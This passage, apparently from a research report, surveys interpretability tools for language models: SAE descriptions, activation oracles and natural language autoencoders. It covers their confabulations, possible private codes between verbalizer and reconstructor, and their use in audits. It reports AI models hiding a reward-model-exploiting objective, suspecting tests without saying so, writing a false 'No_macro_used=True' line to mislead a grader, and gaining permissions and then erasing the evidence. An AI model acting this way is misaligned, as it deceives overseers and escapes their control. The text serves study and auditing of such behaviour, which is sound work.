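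Asking what a word means also assumes that the feature has a meaning. One feature was active on words beginning with "Char", and Gemma's answers included a gift (presumably from "charity") and something charming. A reader couldn't have worked out the spelling pattern from those answers. A prompt that asked the model to repeat the word did better.

An *activation oracle* is a model trained to answer questions about activations. Developers take a copy of the model under study, put an activation into its prompt, and train the copy on questions with known answers, such as the content of a hidden instruction or which tokens came just before (Denamganaï, 2026, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*).

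An oracle's answer can depend on the question as well as the activation. A question such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?" suggests an answer, which the oracle could produce without using the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained several oracles and found that simple rewordings of the question could change their scores by about 10% in either direction. The oracles also confidently made things up. Asked to explain a model's response to a query about bypassing electronic locks, one gave an unrelated account of how people choose memorable brand names.

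### A model trained on existing descriptions

*SAEVerbalizer* (August 2026) trains a model to describe SAE features without being asked a question. The method adds a feature's direction to the model's activations at the end of a fixed prompt and trains the later layers to produce the feature's description. The largest version used Gemma 3 27B and 48,000 descriptions from Neuronpedia.

The trained model then described features that were not in its training data, and a judge model compared the results with Neuronpedia's descriptions. The two descriptions agreed for 52% of features in one random sample and 56% in another that had passed a stricter quality check. Agreement was 81% for a group of features near the start of the dictionary, where good descriptions are more common. Without the training, agreement was at most 2.5%.

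The paper warns that a model trained this way may learn the errors in its training descriptions. Without filtering, the descriptions would have been poor training data. The team inspected 200 random features from one layer and found no coherent pattern in the top-activating examples of 155. Neuronpedia's description was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and an accurate description.

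The team used a judge model to filter out features with inconsistent examples or badly fitting descriptions. The 50 passing features that were checked were generally sound. The filter should remove many false claims about what activates a feature. But the judge saw only the top-activating examples, so a description could pass and still be wrong about weaker activity or the feature's effect. The filter also removes features with no clear input pattern, which probably include many output features.

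The method therefore trains a model to take a feature's direction, which determines what the feature adds to an activation, and describe the text that activates the feature. For example, one feature from the section on intervention tests is active on business rivalry and promotes the word "war". A model that had learned to reproduce Neuronpedia's descriptions perfectly would describe this feature as "competition in business" and omit its effect on the word "war".

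The agreement score can't detect inherited errors, because repeating a wrong description counts as a success. The trained model doesn't always copy its teacher's style, though. Neuronpedia described one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but the trained model's answer was "forever", the word on which the feature's activation was always strongest. This is a selected example, and the paper doesn't measure how often such differences are improvements.

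### How a natural language autoencoder works

An NLA consists of two language models. The *verbalizer* turns an activation into a short text, and the *reconstructor* turns the text back into an activation. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must have carried information about it.

An NLA's description covers everything a model represents in one layer at one token of one text, whereas an SAE description covers a single feature across all texts.

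Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train an NLA in four steps:

1. Run text through the target model and collect activations from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through. Scale them all to the same length.
2. Make two copies of the target model. The verbalizer is a complete copy, with a prompt that asks for a description and contains the activation in place of one token. The reconstructor is a copy of the layers up to the chosen one, with a final adjustment that converts its last activation into a guess at the original.
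3. Give both models a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages cut off at random points and summarises what a language model would use to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.
4. Use reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that led to small errors, and adjusts the reconstructor to make its errors smaller. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style of the warm start.

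The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here $x$ is the original activation, $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt one, and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. If the rebuilt activations have an average squared error of 0.2, and always guessing $\bar{x}$ would give an error of 0.6, the FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.6, or about 0.67.

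The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated. For Gemma 3 27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

The score doesn't require readable text. Some early runs without a warm start ended in garbled text while the FVE kept rising. Readable English comes from the summaries and the penalty. Claude had to guess when writing the summaries, because the prompt told it to focus on what the model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of the passage but showed it only the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this "leads the witness". The verbalizer therefore learns from the start to write what sounds like a report of a model's thoughts.

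Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, also tried an NLA on SAE features. They gave the verbalizer a single feature's direction and sometimes got a reasonable description that matched the feature's top-activating texts. They call the experiment unscientific and don't know why it works. They then tried to grade ordinary feature descriptions by passing them to the reconstructor and comparing the result with the feature's direction. The scores were almost always very bad, so this isn't yet a usable test of the descriptions on a dashboard.

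### True themes and false details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions from the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 into separate claims and check each claim against the text Opus had been processing.

| Kind of claim | Example | Supported by the text | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text is about records of the Joseon dynasty. | 64% | 36% |
| Entity | The text mentions a historical figure called Jungjong. | 28% | 72% |
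| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation. | 24% | 76% |

About three-quarters of the specific claims were false, but these were usually related to the subject. For the Korean text, for instance, the NLA named a historical source that would have fitted but wasn't mentioned. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives another case as a warning, in which the description of an activation from a poem about a carrot quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text.

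A more worrying possibility is that the two models develop a code, in which the verbalizer uses word order or punctuation to pass the reconstructor information that a person can't read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French, all of which preserve the meaning. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly. Condensing a description to two or three sentences lowered it much more, but this also removes information.

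They then deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened it more, on average, than deleting a false one. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the subject had a larger effect than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

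The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although training should gradually favour true claims if they help reconstruction more. When Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three smaller open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims rose with the FVE, as did the number of writing faults. The correlation between FVE and a combined index of these problems was 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 in the three models.

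Lek and colleagues also tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in these NLAs' descriptions were unsupported or contradicted. Yet another model, given only the description, chose the real continuation of the text from ten options 97% to 99% of the time. An NLA description can therefore contain many unsupported or false claims and still carry a lot of information about the text.

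(The figures from the two teams aren't directly comparable, because the models and judges were different. "Unsupported" is also a looser word than "false", since the judge compared claims with the text and had no way to check them against the activation.)

Lek and colleagues point out that the reconstruction score can fail to reward a correct and informative description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and it is correctly described as "horizontal". This rules out half the possibilities, but the reconstructor has to give a single answer, and left and right average to zero. Its best guess is no better than it would be without the description, so the description earns no reward.

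Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation as well as the description. The blurred copy may leave only "up" and "right" as likely answers, in which case "horizontal" helps by ruling out "up". With this training, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 78–84% to 61–73% in the three models, and the descriptions stayed about as informative. Most claims were still unsupported or contradicted, and the new score still doesn't compare claims with the text.

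### An NLA that started from false summaries

In summer 2026, researchers in MATS, an AI safety training programme, tested how much the FVE depends on the descriptions being true. They used Anthropic's released code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only the summaries that Claude wrote for the warm start.

In the main experiment, the researchers told Claude to make every statement in its summaries false but related to the text. One passage advertised a workshop on Latin American textile art, and Claude's summary said the craft originated in Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. Once training was finished, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims in descriptions of 1,000 new passages. The researchers call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the passage, because nobody can check whether it is true of the model's computation.

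| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning closed nearly all of the gap in reconstruction score (FVE) between the two NLAs, but the normal NLA still made about ten times as many plausible claims. For the NLA with false summaries, the share of claims that were plausible rose only from 0.08% to 0.7%. The gap in plausible claims narrowed mostly because the normal NLA became less truthful than it was after the warm start.

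Training removed some kinds of false content. In another run, every summary ended with a call to destroy Carthage, but the verbalizer stopped writing this within the first eighth of reinforcement learning. In a third run, Claude worked a love of Carthage into each summary, and this also soon disappeared almost entirely. Descriptions have a length limit, so a remark that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor. Training does not discourage a false claim that varies with the text, because such a claim can help the reconstructor.

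The researchers suggest two explanations for the high score of the false-start NLA.

One explanation is that a few true statements account for most of the reconstruction quality. Even when told to lie, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly. Earlier work had found that the final paragraph of an NLA description, which is about the last token, matters far more to reconstruction than the rest. The researchers also trained an NLA on final paragraphs alone, and it reached an FVE of 0.67.

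The other is that the false statements follow a pattern. If texts about Latin American crafts tend to produce false claims about European crafts, the reconstructor can learn to infer the real topic from the false claim. Paraphrasing wouldn't expose such a code, because a paraphrase keeps the false meaning, which carries the information.

The 0.67 makes the first explanation more convincing, but it came from a quick side experiment, and both explanations could be partly right. If the reconstruction depends mostly on the last paragraph, a reader could trust that paragraph more and ignore the rest. If the false claims follow a pattern, they carry real information that only the reconstructor can use.

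The experiment was limited to one small, rather old model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used. Even the normal NLA made far fewer plausible claims than the NLA for Opus 4.6, which had a lower FVE (0.61). A larger NLA might depend more on true claims. Both NLAs in the comparison were also mostly wrong, so the experiment doesn't show that a mostly truthful NLA and a mostly false one could score the same.

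Denamganaï proves that the score can't rule this out. Take any NLA and swap words consistently throughout its descriptions, so that "dog" becomes "cat" and the reverse. Call the swap $\sigma$, and give the NLA a new reconstructor $R'$ that undoes the swap before applying the old one, $R$. For every description $z$,

$$R'(\sigma(z)) = R(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(z))) = R(z)$$

so the rebuilt activations, and therefore the FVE, are exactly the same. But anyone who reads the new descriptions in ordinary English will think that the texts about dogs are about cats. A score that compares activations with activations can't tell the two NLAs apart.

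Denamganaï tested whether real NLAs use a private code by using a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer, and so couldn't have learned such a code from it. For Qwen2.5-7B, the outside reconstructor did no worse at telling true accounts of a conversation from false ones, but the NLA for Gemma 3 12B showed some signs of a private code.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

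Šekrst and Geld's *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026) argues on philosophical grounds that a description can pick out the right activation for the reconstructor to rebuild without explaining what that activation does. The argument would apply even to an NLA without private codes or invented quotations.

The main example is an imaginary description with two claims. The first is that the state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only those words to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the second claim won't change the score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class will change the score only to the extent that the new words change the rebuilt activation.

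They call the first part an identifying clause and the second a characterising clause, which in this report's terms is an effect claim. A good reconstruction supports the identifying clause but doesn't test the effect claim. Because both appear in one fluent sentence, the reader can't tell that a test supports only the identifying clause.

In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' deletion experiment, true claims helped reconstruction more than false ones. Šekrst and Geld argue that this doesn't settle the question, because the experiment deleted only claims about the input text and never tested a characterising clause. They also think a claim's closeness to the real activation explains the results better than its truth does. A false claim about the right dynasty helped more than a claim about baking, which was also false but further from the activation.

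Some researchers define faithfulness in a way that doesn't address this problem. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately, by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it, and says that this definition doesn't cover the model's later computation.

Denamganaï's experiments give the argument some empirical support. In one, a judge used an NLA description to pick the true account of a conversation from a set that also included wrong ones. The descriptions worked well when the wrong accounts came from different conversations, but much less well when they were altered versions of the true one, for example with "copyright" in place of "trademark". On a scale where 0% is no better than using a description of something else and 100% is perfect, a language model reading the descriptions scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma in this harder test. When given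 the conversation itself, it scored between 92% and 100%.

The descriptions identified the conversation but were little help in deciding which statements about it were true. These statements were about the text, so the experiment supports only part of the argument. Claims about the model's own processing need a different kind of test.

### Editing a description to change the model's behaviour

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some effect claims directly. They used the couplet from the section on intervention tests, in which the first line ends with "grab it" and the second with "rabbit". The NLA's description mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before Claude Opus 4.6 had written any of the second line.

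This alone is weak evidence of a plan. The verbalizer is a copy of the same model, so it might be able to work out that a line about grabbing a carrot is likely to lead to a rabbit, even if the activation contained only the carrot and the rhyme. The researchers therefore edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" wherever they occurred, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference between the two to the model's real activation at the line break:

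$$x' = x + \alpha\,\lVert x \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}, \qquad \Delta = R(\text{edited}) - R(\text{original})$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. At sufficient strength, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other results were odd, such as a line about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

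Replacing the activation entirely with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The choice of layer may therefore partly explain the disappointing results for Opus.

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the change might simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere. A second experiment avoids this problem. Its prompt told Opus 4.6 that a reward function favours even numbers, then asked for a random odd number. The model nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference at a single token of the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with no change or with a random one. However, small changes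 to the prompt alter the model's behaviour, and the experiment doesn't seem to work through Anthropic's public interface.

Šekrst and Geld accept these results but deny that they support the reconstruction score. Editing the word led the reconstructor to produce a different activation, but the change in the model's output, not the score, showed that this activation mattered. A description that misrepresented the activation's role could have had the same FVE. They also question whether the second edit changed a "belief" about rewards. A representation of the instructions, or a tendency to give even numbers, would probably respond to the edit in the same way.

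They are right about the score, but the edits are still evidence for parts of the descriptions, because the interventions could have failed. The rabbit edit supports the claim that something described as "rabbit" influences the rhyme. It doesn't distinguish "the model plans to end the line with 'rabbit'" from "the poem is about a rabbit", because the researchers changed every related word at once. A better test would edit only the statement about the end of the line. If the model then changed the rhyme but kept the rabbit as its subject, that would be much stronger evidence that it plans the rhyme.

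### Reading for themes and checking the rest

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues know that their descriptions can't be taken literally. They advise reading them for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, and confirming anything important by another method. In their data, claims that recurred over the last ten tokens of a text were more likely to be true.

This advice is sensible for claims about the text, which is where the evidence for it comes from. But people use an NLA to learn things about the model that aren't in the text, and nobody knows whether themes and repetition are as good a guide to those. For example, a verbalizer that tends to describe models as suspicious might repeat this at every token, whether or not it is accurate.

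Even claims about processing can be confirmed by another method. In one case, a calculation tool gave Opus 4.6 the wrong answer, 492, and the model reported the correct one, 491, without mentioning the difference. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 and was using that answer. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an answer, supported this by showing that the model's earlier answer had more influence than the tool's.

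Šekrst and Geld object that this safeguard is weakest where people most need it. If investigators suspect a model of having a hidden objective or of recognising a test, they have no independent record of what it wants or believes. This is a serious problem, but claims about these states can still be tested. Researchers can change a state and check whether the effect matches its claimed role, without knowing what the model believes.

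Šekrst and Geld propose a procedure of this kind. An investigator edits only the characterising clause and rebuilds the activation. If the activation doesn't change, reconstruction gives the clause no support, and the report should mark it as unverified. If it does change, the investigator steers the model with the difference and checks whether its behaviour changes as the clause implies. They also want reports to list identifying and characterising claims separately and to give the error rate for claims that can be checked. They treat that rate as a minimum for claims that can't be checked, though they admit that nothing guarantees the two are alike.

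Denamganaï tested whether descriptions reveal one fact about a model's processing, namely whether a hint in the prompt caused its answer. The right answer was known because Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B answered each multiple-choice question both with and without the hint. A simple classifier trained on the activations could detect when the hint had caused the answer, so the activations contained this information. But the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of the information. An activation oracle did little better, though it received only a general request to describe the activation, and a direct question about the hint might have helped.

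## Audits: do descriptions lead investigators to the right answer?

People read descriptions to find out what is wrong with a model, and a partly false description can still help them find it. Researchers can measure whether descriptions help with an *auditing game*. They train a model to have a hidden objective, give investigators tools for studying it, and count how often the investigators identify the objective. If investigators with descriptions succeed more often than those without, the descriptions helped. Researchers can establish this without judging whether each description is true.

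### A model that exploits its grader

One such game uses a test model that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues introduced in 2025. Its hidden objective involves the *reward model*, a separate model that scores a language model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5. This version first learned from made-up documents about a fictitious Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

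To win, an investigator has to discover that the model knows it is exploiting errors in reward models, not just notice that it puts chocolate in every recipe.

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers had AI agents play the game. Unlike people, agents can play it many times without remembering the answer. A single agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The researchers had used this game to develop the agents, so the agents may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

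Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with access to SAE features succeeded only when the SAE's training data included the documents about the fictitious paper. The SAE may therefore have worked as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. In a real audit, such documents could be extremely rare or absent.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained an NLA and a new SAE on general text without those documents. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it didn't know about the original game, and varied its tools and its access to the test model's training data:

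| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the SAE | Effect of adding the NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | No reliable improvement | Wins rose from under 3% to 12–15% |
| The documents from the first stage only | No reliable improvement | No benefit, because searching already worked well |
| Everything | No reliable improvement | More wins |

(The percentages come from Anthropic's announcement of the work.)

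In a typical successful audit without training data, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found NLA descriptions that linked it to known reward-model biases. Some descriptions even mentioned the Oxford study. The NLA helped agents connect an odd behaviour to its cause, but it didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found.

An agent with the NLA still failed at least 85% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose the layer because earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias there, which made the test easier. Auditors of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose, and NLAs for a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

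The verbalizer also started as a copy of the test model, so its own weights already contained information about the fictitious paper. This is fair in a test of usefulness, since auditors could start a verbalizer from a copy of a real model. But success doesn't show whether the reference to reward models came from the activation or from the verbalizer's weights.

### Why planted secrets can be easy to find

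Simpler tests use models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports results for 12 such models, whose secret words were "moon", "ship" and "snow". The verbalizers were trained only on the original models, but their descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the secret-keeping model and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models. The most informative positions came before the user's prompt, when the model had not yet written any hints. This is evidence that the verbalizer does not only guess the word from hints in the text.

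Real problems may be harder to spot than planted ones. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Would this change your answer?* that narrow training often makes a planted secret appear in the activations as something unrelated to the prompt, so an auditor can find it by looking for concepts that don't belong. When a model misbehaves without such training, the cause is often something in the prompt, so descriptions that mention it don't look unusual.

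### Predicting ordinary behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether descriptions help to explain behaviour that nobody planted. Their system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected answers, mostly to real users' prompts, and then edits the prompts to find out what causes them. For example, when given a short program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`, Gemma-3-27B answered that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, although the real range is 2 to 11. The parameter names apparently caused the error, since the model made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers with the original names but in only 1 of 30 after CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b".

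Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted whether particular edits would change a behaviour. In one condition, it had only the conversation. In the others, it could also use an activation oracle, an NLA, or an SAE with feature descriptions from Neuronpedia. Across 1,294 predictions about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B, none of the tools led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

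The descriptions influenced Opus's predictions. For the program above, the NLA's description mentioned "a random integer between min and max", which helped Opus realise that the names were responsible. But other descriptions misled Opus or left out what it needed. The descriptions nearly always mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but both were usually visible in the conversation anyway. Among the edits that changed a behaviour, only 0.6% had NLA descriptions that explicitly said this part of the prompt caused the behaviour.

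This is a strict test, because some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit. Karvonen and colleagues also limited the tools to reading activations, since interventions could come close to running the experiment that Opus was supposed to predict. The results are therefore evidence against using descriptions alone to identify causes, but not against using them to choose an intervention.

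*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found a similar weakness with planted hints. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions with a mark beside a wrong option, and the test was whether descriptions from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) showed that the mark had caused a wrong answer. Performance improved early in the NLA's training and then stopped improving. Changes that helped on most of the paper's other tests, such as giving the NLA activations from many layers, didn't help on this one.

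Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. In Denamganaï's similar experiment, however, the activations did contain evidence of the hint's influence, but the descriptions left it out.

### Does the model know it is being tested?

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves better than it otherwise would. Models sometimes state their suspicion openly, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. They had no planted answer to check their findings against.

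For each conversation, they took 50 random tokens from the model's responses and described the activation at each one. A grading model looked for signs that Opus recognised a test, and a single positive description was enough to flag the conversation. They then changed the conditions in three ways that should affect the model's suspicion:

- *Tests and real use.* They compared 16 evaluations with ordinary conversations. More than 5% of conversations were flagged in 10 of the evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The rate was 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 16% for a test of destructive coding. It was below 1% for ordinary use of Claude's website.
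- *Steering.* They computed a direction from the difference between a prompt that told the model it was undergoing testing and a matched prompt that didn't. In six evaluations, adding this direction raised the rate and subtracting it lowered the rate.
- *Realism.* Claude rewrote prompts from 11 evaluations to sound more like real requests. An exam question about a chemical compound, for example, became a message from someone who had just made it in a laboratory. The rate fell or stayed the same in every evaluation, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

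The comparison also included 50 internal coding conversations. Two (4%) were flagged, both about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat 4% as an approximate background rate, but with only 50 conversations the true rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 14%.

Flagging a conversation on the basis of one description also makes the measure sensitive to rare mistakes. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, and the mistakes were independent, the share of conversations flagged by mistake would be

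$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.05$$

or about 5%. The measure can miss awareness too. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, it openly mentioned its suspicions more often than the NLA measure detected them, probably because 50 tokens are a small part of a long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore warn that the measure is useful only for comparing conditions. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

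In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the model differs between tests and ordinary use, but question whether it is a belief about being tested. They suggest it could instead represent how artificial a prompt is, or the typical format of a benchmark. A representation of either would probably be more active on evaluations and less active when the prompts are rewritten to be more realistic.

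Some of the flagged descriptions could mean that the model recognised the style of a question without concluding that anyone was testing it. Examples include "Consistent with swebench task format" and a reference to "MMLU-style question conventions" (MMLU is a well-known set of exam questions). A teacher helping a pupil can similarly recognise an exam question without thinking that they are being tested themselves.

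The steering result is harder to explain this way, because the direction came from telling the model about a test rather than from an artificial format. But it shows only that the descriptions change when researchers add or subtract something related to testing, not that the same thing produced the original descriptions.

A better test would separate how artificial a prompt sounds from whether the model believes it is being tested. Researchers could pair an exam question with convincing evidence that a real student needs help, and a natural-sounding request with evidence that it is a test. If the NLA measure followed the evidence and not the style, it would be much more likely to reflect a belief.

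Other evidence suggests that Opus 4.6 can often recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. This makes unspoken awareness more plausible in general, but it doesn't confirm any particular NLA description.

### A description that led to faulty training data

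Investigators could check their answer in another case from the same model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. In one conversation, NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the prompt had mentioned vodka, the most obvious clue. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

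They then examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. Descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to treat the users as native speakers of those languages on very little evidence.

This suggested that the cause might be foreign-language conversations in the training data in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched the data and found examples.

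The faulty data is good evidence for the explanation because anyone with access can inspect it, whether or not they trust the NLA. Retraining the model without that data would be a stronger test of whether it caused the switching. The evaluation-awareness case has no equivalent record of what the model believed.

It's less clear how much the descriptions were needed. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models a summary of the behaviour, without any NLA output, and asked for five possible causes. Opus 4.1 included the faulty-data explanation among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six. The researchers repeated the test with three other cases from the NLA paper, and the published explanation was among the first three guesses at least 80% of the time.

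Karvonen and colleagues already knew the answers when they wrote the summaries, which may have made guessing easier. Investigators might also have thought of the faulty data without an NLA. The descriptions could still have helped them choose it over other guesses, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Descriptions in system cards

Developers publish system cards, which report the tests they ran on a model and the risks they found. Anthropic's recent cards use descriptions of activations as part of the evidence. In one example from the Claude Mythos Preview card, the model had to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and put the line `No_macro_used=True` in its script. NLA descriptions suggested that the model was trying to mislead whoever graded the task, although the model never mentioned a grader.

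Bazzani and Mossing describe two more cases. An early version of Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra permissions on a computer and then removed the evidence. NLA descriptions presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used NLAs to find conversations in which the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned.

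*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods in the Mythos Preview card, notes that the verbalizer may confabulate but that the card treats consistent mentions across several positions as solid evidence. However, a general bias in the verbalizer would also produce consistent mentions (see the previous section).

In a blog post about their results, Karvonen and colleagues say that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tool's output with what a reader could learn from the conversation alone. That comparison matters in the macro example, where the false line in the script already suggests concealment. The description therefore adds less than it would if the script looked innocent, and its main new claim is that the model was thinking about a grader.

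Karvonen and colleagues also point out that a claim about a model's beliefs often implies a claim about causes. For instance, a card might include the claim that a model regarded its bypass of a permission system as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the system had it thought that doing so was illegitimate. They advise treating such causal claims as suggestive until someone has tested them by changing the prompt or the activations. In the macro case, researchers could tell the model that nobody will grade its work and see whether it still adds the false line.

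Researchers often take these readings after the model has acted, so a description that mentions deception may reflect the model's recognition of what it has just done rather than an earlier intention to deceive.

Šekrst and Geld argue that the standard of evidence for a description should depend on its use. The clearer reporting they propose may be enough for exploratory work, but they think a claim about an activation's role should pass an intervention test before auditors include it in their findings.

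Outside reviewers often can't run such tests because they have no access to the model's activations. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, argues that external evaluators need this access to deal with awareness that a model doesn't express. Without it, they can check a published description only against the conversation.

### Why true descriptions can be less useful

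The SAE failed in the auditing game partly because the features agents found were not the ones they needed. Agents found features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes. That feature's description may have been accurate, but it added nothing for an agent that had already noticed the chocolate. The agent needed to know why the model added chocolate, and the SAE had no clear feature for reward-model bias.

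Bazzani and Mossing tested whether making descriptions more truthful makes them more useful. They briefly trained an NLA further, using a judge that rewarded verifiably true claims and penalised verifiably false ones. The descriptions became substantially more accurate about the text but did not clearly improve overall on the other tests. The NLA also became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had added to the activations by steering.

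Applying the same pressure throughout training made the descriptions vague. For example, one passage was about a Korean language event and mentioned Cornell gift cards. The ordinary NLA described a Korean language club and wrongly placed it at Loyola in Chicago. The NLA with constant supervision described an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation", probably at a university. This is closer to the truth but gives an investigator less to follow up.

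A wrong detail does little harm if the investigator can easily check it. Someone who searched the training data for "Loyola" would find nothing useful, but could still find the right document by searching for Korean language events. In the language-switching case, the idea that a user was "really" Russian could have led to the faulty data even if it was false. An investigator who has no data to search and no way to intervene can't correct such mistakes, and so could report a specific but false description as the finding.
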